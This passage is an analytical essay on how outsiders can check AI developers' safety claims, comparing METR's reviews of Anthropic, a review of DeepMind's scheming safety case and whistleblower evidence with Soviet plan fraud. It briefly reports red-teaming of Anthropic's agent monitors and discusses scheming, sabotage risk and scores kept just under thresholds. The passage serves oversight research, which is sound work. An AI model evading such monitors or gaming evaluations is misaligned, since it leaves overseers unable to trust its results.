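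In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and found that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated research, the use of AI to develop better AI. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said that accurate answers to such questions were difficult to get. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

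Much of the evidence behind the February report was not public, including internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR saw some of it through other work with Anthropic but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

Reviewers' access and rights also varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

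A reviewer who only reads about a safeguard does not know how well it works. METR's *Updates* page lists a separate exercise in March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The attacks exposed several new weaknesses.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR got much wider access to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

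The records also covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try these models. It therefore had to rely on the company's records of their performance.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

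The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

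Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a reader with only the public models could explain the faster progress as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Including the newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Satellite images and tests of released models could not have supplied those data points.

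Internal records can mislead too. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. The polls weren't meant as publicity, but employees can misjudge their own productivity just as easily in private.

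METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what was slowing research, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and identify the findings that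 depended on it.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a competitor could use an account of which methods worked. But an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact. METR saw the redacted material, so readers have to trust METR rather than the company alone. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust it more than was ideal.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's disclosure that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. These disclosures show that refusing payment is not enough to make an assessor independent, though they do not show that the assessment was biased.

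Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, partway through the project and before METR had reached a conclusion. Internal records could answer that question, but satellites could not. Outsiders still do not know how the computing was divided, though the cancellation is not evidence that the company neglected safety.

### Almost a factor of two

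METR's access also allowed a direct comparison between what Anthropic believed in August and what it told the public. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a more hesitant private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

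METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally consistent with the private central estimate, and Anthropic had not invented a number. But it had left out its uncertainty where that uncertainty mattered most. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is usually trivial, but the company's safety framework set a threshold at 2.

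Cotra (2026) explains the rule's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than more computing or other resources. The framework took effect in July, and the August risk report includes a section on changes to this threshold.

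METR's estimate of "twice as fast" does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the framework's threshold, because the two use different baselines. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the framework uses the fastest sustained pace of an earlier period. If that earlier pace was 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, twice METR's baseline is only about 1.7 times the framework's (2 / 1.2). METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers progress overall.

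In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had crossed it.

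Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other companies go faster.

On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It explained why in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models. Because the rule covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could say this without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

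### Google DeepMind's safety case without the internal files

Reviewers who have only the published document can still find faults in its reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) show this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

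The argument was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation in order to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so the conclusion was that it could not cause such harm.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They challenged its first step, the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty software that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls let both faulty changes through without anyone needing stealth. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had not established the need for exceptional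 stealth.

They thought the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do in those tests, but only weak support to claims about the model in actual use.

The reviewers could not answer other questions from the published paper. They could not tell whether "the model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000. The paper did not define severe harm. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", but the reviewers wanted a clearer scale and chose their own definition. They also had no documents identifying hazards or estimating risks, and did not know whether such documents existed.

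Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. It was unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. If it was only research, many of the missing documents would not be a failing, because the reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision. Barrett and colleagues praised the paper as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field, not to this company alone.

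METR's access let it compare a company's public statement with the company's private estimate. Without such access, Barrett and colleagues could still criticize an argument, but they had to spend much of their time reconstructing information that Google DeepMind may already have had.

### Filings, lawsuits and leaks

A developer has a different reason to be careful in securities filings. Under American law, a company can be liable to people who buy shares in its public offering if its registration statement contains a material false statement or omission, even if the mistake was honest. California's SB 53, by contrast, exempts false statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

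The company still writes the filing, with help from its lawyers and the banks selling the shares. They choose facts that matter to investors, who may care little about a danger that won't affect the share price. Liability also encourages them to list every risk they can think of, often as something that "may" happen. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, then announced days later that it had met it.

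Such a warning might deter cautious investors but attract others who see faster research as a competitive advantage, so it is hard to tell whether a company has more reason to overstate or understate the risk in a filing. Readers can at least compare the filing with the company's safety reports, since an executive who plays down a risk in one and stresses it in the other will have to explain the difference.

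A company's opponent in a lawsuit can demand documents that the company would rather keep private. The company's lawyers search for them and may withhold confidential legal advice, and a judge can keep others sealed. The public mostly sees the documents that one side thinks will help it win.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, led to the release of private emails about the company's early plans. OpenAI published some in March 2024. In one, from January 2016, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Musk's lawyers later filed other emails as exhibits. The 2016 email is useful evidence of what OpenAI's founders meant by "open", because Sutskever wrote it long before the dispute. But each side released the emails that suited it, and emails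 about strategy cannot confirm or refute the result of a safety test.

When documents leak, one employee may decide what outsiders see. A genuine memo can still give a false impression if only its author held the view it expresses, or if a colleague corrected it the next day. The captured Soviet plan was safer evidence in this respect because analysts had the whole volume, not a few selected pages.

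Congress could demand a wider set of records. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full assessment. Legislators would then choose which records to request, but they would need to know enough about the company to request the right ones. A subpoena could recover the evidence that Anthropic removed from the assessment, but not a finding on how the company divides its computing, because METR never completed that check.

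## Evidence from insiders and investigators

A subpoena can recover only written records, and Soviet managers who added fictitious output to their reports rarely kept a record of doing so. For decades, Western researchers learned about plan fraud mainly from the Soviet press and from emigrants. When the archives opened, historians could compare the emigrants' accounts with the files of prosecutors and Party investigators.

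### What emigrants told interviewers

The economist Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet citizens who ended up in Western Europe after the Second World War, among them army deserters and forced labourers from German factories. The interviewees said managers often "borrowed" output from the next month, but that inventing a figure outright was a great crime that few people risked.

Interviewers in the 1980s heard much the same. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson questioned former employees of the statistical system and concluded that plan fraud was widespread but usually small. A former ministry official told them that no serious person falsified a report, because "Everyone is checking up all the time." Nearly all of Susan Linz's informants, apart from the accountants, knew about falsified reports, but they described the falsification as marginal. Paul Gregory, who interviewed former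 economic officials, concluded that the authorities tolerated small deceptions but not large ones.

Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, brings these findings together and points out their limits. The Soviet government let only fairly junior staff emigrate, and many of them knew of frauds second-hand. A factory clerk might know that the director borrowed output, but not that regional Party leaders were organising a larger fraud. Gregory (2010), in *Appendix*, also warns that interviews need different treatment from statistics. But emigrants had little reason to flatter the system they had left, which makes their moderate account more believable.

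Berliner's *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, written after the archives opened, reports that Party investigators had worried about the same things as Western scholars, including managers' false reports. The files also held some surprises, such as how often documents disappeared from local Party and government offices.

### The frauds that reached Moscow

Harrison studied two sets of cases from the archives. The first set resulted from a secret decree of July 16, 1946, which ordered prosecutors and courts to stop treating plan fraud leniently. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and officials in the Soviet republics sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. The summaries covered about three-quarters of the trials in the smaller republics but only a quarter of those in Russia, probably the more serious or complicated ones.

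The second set came from the Party Control Commission, which investigated misconduct by Party members. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and took up about 1,000. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 investigations of plan fraud, and investigators considered 88 of the complaints substantiated. Nobody knows how the commission chose which cases to investigate.

The fraud averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the Party cases. For example, if a farm had to deliver 100 tons, delivered 75 and reported 100, the fraud was 25 percent of the plan, and the report overstated the delivery by a third. Many files did not include the size of the fraud, and Harrison had it for only ten trials when analysing the sentences.

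These frauds were far larger than the marginal ones emigrants described, but the two kinds of evidence do not conflict, because the emigrants described everyday practice while the files mostly contain cases that somebody thought worth reporting to Moscow. The 25 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much Soviet industry exaggerated its output.

Harrison used the files to estimate how much small fraud went unreported. In surveys of modern scientists, 2 percent admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser malpractice, a ratio of 1 to 17. Harrison assumed that Soviet fraud had the same ratio, that a third of major frauds came to light, and that one reported case in 20 was minor. On these assumptions, for every 19 major frauds and one minor fraud in the files, there would have been 57 major and 969 minor frauds in reality. Because the ratio comes from a very different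 group of people, the result only illustrates how many small frauds the files could have missed.

The emigrants seem to have overestimated how reliably the state punished large frauds. The postwar courts jailed most offenders and sentenced four to death, but that campaign soon faded. Four out of five of the Party cases ended in a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the size of a fraud and the penalty. A Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 said the "gunfire" on plan fraud weakened as the target became more important.

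### Four ways to fake a fulfilled plan

Harrison sorted the schemes by how managers protected themselves from exposure.

| Scheme | How it worked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | The manager met the target with hidden reserves | A cotton farm used undeclared land to make its yields look higher |
| Coinsurance | The buyer agreed to wait for goods that the seller reported as finished | A tank factory finished its August quota in mid-September |
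| Uninsured deception | The manager had no partner and no plan to make up the shortfall | A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers |
| Joint venture | Seller and buyer faked a sale so that both met their targets | Farms "sold" potatoes that they never delivered |

The tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on August 31, 1943, that it had met its target for the month. It did not meet the target until September 15, which left too little time for September's quota. The regional Party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly. On October 2 the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, although it did not finish that work until October 15. On October 6 the minister in charge of tank production congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition, and its workers began to grumble because they knew it had not earned the prize.

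The buyer could have exposed the delay but might need a similar favour later. The regional secretary had a reason to help because Moscow judged regional leaders by whether the factories and farms under them met their plans.

Joint ventures gave the buyer a more direct interest in false reporting. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine could not supply enough potatoes. The state purchasing office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons, to be delivered in spring, and paid them 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. The farms would have to buy back any potatoes they failed to deliver at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. In spring they had none, so they paid 1.4 million rubles and lost 720,000. But they could show that they had met the plan, and the purchasing office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. The people who went without potatoes lived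 in the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine and had no part in the arrangement.

Harrison also looked for signs of successful concealment. Conspirators need enough partners to back up their stories, but each extra partner is another person who might talk. If mid-sized groups were best at hiding, they should be rare among those caught. In the trials, 37 cases had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six to twelve. Harrison infers that groups of three to five were best at escaping detection.

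The evidence for this is thin. The three counts cover only 48 of the 59 trials, and if the other 11 had three to five defendants, the gap would disappear. The gap is hard to see at all in the Party cases, where 39 involved one or two people, 34 involved three to five and 14 involved more. Groups of three to five may also have been uncommon to begin with. Harrison has posted the coded data for *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so others can check the counts.

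### The Ryazan affair

The largest known joint venture began with a pledge to increase meat production. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption, which required roughly tripling production. In December 1958 the Party in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, pledged 75,000 tons for the next year, well above the 48,400 tons it had just reported. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reports that the region's leader, Aleksei Larionov, phoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later, an official arrived from Moscow and asked the region, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, to double the pledge to 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page on January 9, 1959.

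By October 1 the region was 25,000 tons short of its second milestone of 102,000 tons, but within ten days it reported another 26,300. Larionov then set up a "meat commission" that phoned district leaders before dawn to demand more cattle. On December 16 Ryazan announced that it had delivered all 150,000 tons. National newspapers celebrated, and both Larionov and one of his most reliable district secretaries became Heroes of Socialist Labour.

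A commission from Moscow later worked out where the tonnage had come from.

| Source of the reported meat in 1959 | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on the market, often in other regions | 39,500 |
| Cattle "delivered" on paper but kept on farms for fattening | 31,200 |
| Sales in which no goods changed hands | 16,800 |
| Total | 147,500 |

Only 40 percent of the meat Ryazan announced was real output from the region. Purchases from outside the region were legal, but they cost 237 million rubles and added nothing to the country's supply. The government had also authorised farms to keep thin cattle for fattening and count their current weight, but Ryazan officials counted some animals twice and invented others. The last category was outright fraud, in which shops sold meat back to the farms on paper and the farms submitted it again as new. Gorlizki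 thinks the commission's figure for this fraud was too low, which could account for the missing 2,500 tons.

Larionov had protectors in Moscow. In spring 1959 agriculture ministry inspectors found deception on 11 state farms, but the investigation stopped after Larionov and two colleagues visited Moscow. In October two statisticians came to investigate the sudden 26,300 tons, and their office recalled them after Larionov complained.

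Larionov promised 200,000 tons of meat for 1960, although the region had already slaughtered much of its herd and its collective farms were almost 350 million rubles in debt. Reports of the fraud were reaching Moscow by midsummer. Larionov killed himself on September 22, shortly before his dismissal. Investigations spread to other regions and led to the largest removal of regional leaders since Stalin's death. In Ryazan the Party expelled five leading officials, but nobody there went on trial. A decree of May 1961 set prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

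The central leadership also protected itself by continuing to maintain that Ryazan had met two annual plans, although a full member of the Party's ruling Presidium had told a closed meeting that the true figure was 60,000 tons. Khrushchev had publicly endorsed the promise before there were any results to check, so he had a stake in the false figure by the time the fraud came out.

### Why reporting a fraud rarely paid

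In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a purchasing office in one of Ryazan's districts, wrote letters to Khrushchev and the Party Control Commission about the sales that existed only on paper. He said the farms had met the plan and the shops had recorded a profit, but asked, "Where is the meat?"

Within five weeks the district secretary had assembled 43 people for a meeting, where 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the Party. More than 60 local officials signed a statement calling his claims slander, and he backed down. One of Larionov's protectors in Moscow later asked how the leadership could have disbelieved so many comrades. The signatures added little evidence, however, because many of the signers had reasons to protect the same scheme.

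Soviet whistleblowers usually complained to distant authorities about people who controlled their jobs. Almost everyone had also broken some rule to get work done, so the accused could easily find something to use against the accuser. Even so, investigators depended on insiders. Every self-insurance case in Harrison's files came to light because an insider complained, typically about the manager's other abuses, such as favouring relatives.

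Pressure from above only partly explains the fraud in Ryazan. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region whose leader was at least as much of a bully and just as determined to win the meat race. In 1959 Kirov reported less than 1,000 tons of sales that existed only on paper and 3,100 tons of cattle held for fattening. Its leader kept dismissing his subordinates, so they had no long-standing allies they could trust to lie for them. In Ryazan, 15 of the 18 district secretaries closest to Larionov in 1956 were still in their posts in May 1960, and several had already helped to inflate milk figures. Two regions are too few to prove Gorlizki's explanation, but the milk frauds suggest that people who take part in small deceptions can become prepared to take part in large ones.

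### Did cheating stay constant?

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed what became known as the "law of equal cheating". He saw no reason to think that managers falsified more in one year than in another, and constant exaggeration does not distort growth rates. Grossman complained that the idea had gained an "unmerited throne" because it was convenient and nobody had a better one.

The number of Harrison's Party cases rose and fell in three waves, during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Harrison concludes that these waves reflect an increase in cheating rather than investigators simply looking harder. A crackdown normally sweeps up smaller offences, which lowers the average loss, but here the average loss rose by more than 10 percent for each additional case in a year. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had paid too little attention to fraud in agriculture. Harrison suggests that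 cheating may have increased because managers copied one another and years of steady growth had made exposure seem unlikely.

Rising exaggeration distorts annual growth figures more when the rise is fast. Suppose output actually grows by 5 percent a year while exaggeration rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. If the rise happens in a single year, officials will report growth of 8.1 percent for that year. If it is spread over 20 years, it adds only about 0.15 percentage points a year to reported growth. Harrison therefore considers plan fraud an unlikely source of error in long-run growth figures but thinks it may have distorted those for particular years, so Nove's law was a reasonable approximation over decades but not for 1959.

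The direction of cheating can also change. The Jamestown Foundation explains that after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian firms had reason to under-report output to avoid tax, while some still over-reported to obtain loans or subsidies. AI developers' incentives can change similarly when a new law attaches duties to a high-risk rating. Such a change could alter how a company skews its results, so readers should be wary of comparing models from before and after it, even if they assume the company otherwise skews every model's results by the same amount.

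### What AI company employees have said

Employees at AI companies have spoken publicly far more freely than Soviet factory staff could, but much of what they have said is about the dangers of the technology or their employer's priorities. Specific, first-hand claims about how a company tests or reports safety are more useful for checking a system card.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, helped organise the employees' open letter of June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that he made only one specific complaint in the newspaper article about the letter. He said some employees thought Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged running small tests in India with an early version of the model, which the two companies' joint safety board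 had not reviewed beforehand. Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, like many of the emigrants' stories, but it proved more accurate than Microsoft's first reply.

In July 2024 an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and said, "We basically failed at the process" (quoted in techyes, *Openai safety concerns agi*). OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. If the employee was right, the launch date put pressure on testers much as the end of the month did on Soviet factories. The employee did not say that any published result was false.

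Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) reports that two senior executives there, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had doubted whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, should lead the development of very powerful AI. All three insiders knew the company well, but readers cannot check their opinions against a record.

The departures continued in February 2026, when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". In October David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay criticising the company's culture and calling for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry. KLVI AM 560's *OpenAI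 Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, which counts somewhat in the company's favour.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years. Coxon said that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and one of them partly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, said that he and others did worry about this and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His estimate covers models that nobody has built yet, so it does not contradict Anthropic's finding that the catastrophic risks from its existing models were low.

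In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the dispute concerned the model's ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability, but said that it had relied on "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him, according to Fortune (2026). Both sides were arguing from documents, but an employee who had attended the internal discussions could say whether the experts had agreed.

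### Agreements that silence employees and laws that protect them

Until 2024, OpenAI's departing employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company's exit papers threatened to take away shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause should not have been there. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In July, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. The silence of people who left either company before these changes is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

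SB 53 has protected some AI employees in California since January 1, 2026. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the law, the developer may not punish them for disclosing it or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

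These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who sees an altered result may have to rely on more general labour law. The law protects covered employees who take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a journalist. Federal securities rules separately forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

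The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It also covers contractors and former employees, and protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Evtiukhin's experience suggests judging all these laws by whether, in practice, the accused can find out who complained before anyone has examined the evidence.

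A good anonymous survey could reach people who would never make a formal complaint. The staff surveys and polls that Anthropic used in 2026 covered how employees used AI and how much it sped up their work, but not whether anybody had pressed for a softer safety report. The surveys of scientists that Harrison cites are a better model, because they had separate questions about inventing data and about lesser faults such as dropping inconvenient results. Respondents might still lie, and those with grievances might be keener to answer. But a survey would let junior staff in every team report what they had seen, not just the few people who resign in public.

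### Who might play the colluding buyer?

Soviet factories needed the buyer's help to overstate their output, because the buyer would notice missing goods. An AI developer might not need an accomplice, because an overstated safety score doesn't leave a customer short of goods. Still, the Soviet cases suggest looking at anyone who receives a safety report and gains from a good one.

A customer may want to use a new model as soon as possible, and an evaluator may want to be invited back. A regulator that has praised a company's safety framework would be embarrassed if the framework failed, much as Khrushchev was by the Ryazan affair. Each may therefore have a motive to accept a weak report without asking hard questions, but this is a hypothesis, not evidence that anyone has done so.

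The Bing test partly supports this. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest partner, stood to gain from an early start, and went ahead without the joint board's review. But neither company is known to have issued a false safety report about the test, so this is a case of a partner skipping a check, not colluding in a false result.

Several other cases count against the hypothesis. OpenAI had paid for many of the FrontierMath problems, yet Epoch AI published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning although it depended on the company for access. AISI supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra but also reported behaviour that was not apparent from OpenAI's overall safety claim. However, this evidence consists only of published disagreements, and successful collusion would not produce any.

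The buyer and seller of the Ovruch potatoes could both profit on paper because other people went hungry. A company whose AI model leaks its customer records bears much of the loss, so it has good reason to check the developer's claims about data security. It has less reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If AI has colluding buyers, the Ovruch case suggests that they are more likely to let through weak claims about catastrophic risk than about everyday reliability.

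Investigators could also look for the numerical pattern seen in Soviet plan fraud. Managers who lied usually claimed to have just met the target, since a higher claim would have brought a higher target the next year. In the 16 Party cases that give the figure, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. The equivalent for AI would be a cluster of dangerous-ability scores just below the level that triggers extra safeguards. A single near miss, such as the factor of 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic against a threshold of 2, could easily be innocent. A long run of near misses across several models would be a good reason to ask for the raw scores.

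## Evidence from gaps and revisions

An outsider who can't get a company's raw scores can still compare what it publishes now with what it published before. If a result disappears or the wording of a commitment changes, the news may have turned bad at that point. Western analysts of the Soviet Union often relied on such gaps, with mixed success.

### Why a missing figure can count as bad news

Suppose a harvest is equally likely to be 160, 180, 200 or 220 million tons, and everyone knows the government has measured it. If the government publishes nothing, outsiders might guess the average, 190. A government with a harvest of 200 or 220 would look better by publishing. Once outsiders realise this, they take silence to mean 160 or 180, so a government with 180 has a reason to publish too. In the end only a government with the worst harvest stays silent, so outsiders can treat a missing figure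 as 160.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It assumes that outsiders know the figure exists and would believe it if it were published, and that the government cares only about looking good. A state that wants to hide its food reserves from an enemy may withhold figures for a good harvest as well as a bad one.

The argument also fails where officials routinely withhold good figures as well as bad ones. Suppose good and bad harvests are equally common. If officials withhold 90 percent of the bad figures and 10 percent of the good ones, a missing figure is bad 90 percent of the time. If they withhold 95 percent of the bad and 90 percent of the good, a missing figure is bad only 51 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent for all harvests.

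Soviet statistics were close to the second case from the mid-1930s to 1956. Fomin (2026) notes in *The history of secrecy in the context of wars* that the main statistical yearbook shrank from 690 pages in 1935 to 207 in 1939. Censors worked from a secret list of banned subjects. Shortly before the war, their chief complained that 2,428 secrets had reached the press in two years, including the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber.

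Fomin, who openly defends Soviet secrecy, says it grew from 1932 because of the danger of war after Japan occupied Manchuria. That danger could plausibly explain hiding rubber capacity, but not samovar output, which Allen recalled was also a state secret. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, a missing samovar figure was not evidence that the samovar industry was in trouble. Gaps became more informative after 1956, when the government published enough for a missing series to stand out.

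### The missing harvest of 1981

Officials sometimes obscured a bad figure instead of withholding it. According to the newspaper report *Russians face grave shortage of meat, milk*, the planning chief, Nikolai Baibakov, announced the 1980 grain harvest as a complicated formula that ordinary citizens were unlikely to understand, as officials had done after earlier poor crops. Analysts who had the previous years' figures could work out the harvest from this kind of formula. If the five-year average is 205 million tons and the first four years total 836 million, the fifth must be 189 million.

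In November 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave no harvest figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Top Soviet planner admits lag in key areas of output* (1981) called this "usually a sure indication" of an embarrassing shortfall. The annual report on the plan also left out the grain crop. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote in *USSR* (1982) that the omission confirmed an extremely poor crop, well below the 189 million tons harvested in 1980 and the 236 million planned.

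USDA had followed the drought through the summer and had estimated the crop at 175 million tons by early October, so it did not depend on the omission. The omission supported its view that the crop was bad but did not show how bad. By May 1983, USDA had lowered its estimate to 160 million tons (USDA 1983). The official figure, released later in the decade, was about 158 million.

The pattern was less consistent for individual republics. USDA's table had 1981 figures for only two of the 15 Soviet republics, Belorussia and Moldavia. Belorussia's harvest had risen from 5.0 to 5.7 million tons, but Moldavia's had fallen from 2.8 to 2.3 million, so a published figure was not always good news.

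The Soviet government then kept the next few harvests secret too. It later reported about 187 million tons for 1982 and 192 million for 1983, close to the 1980 crop, which it had published. An analyst who took each missing figure as a sign of another disaster would have been wrong. USDA, which kept making its own estimates, put the 1982 crop at about 180 million tons.

### The infant mortality series that stopped

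The Soviet infant mortality rate, the number of babies per 1,000 live births who die before their first birthday, had officially been falling since 1950. Then it rose from 22.9 in 1971 to 31.4 in 1976, according to Anderson and Silver's *Growth and Diversity of the Population of the Soviet Union*. The government stopped publishing the series partway through this rise.

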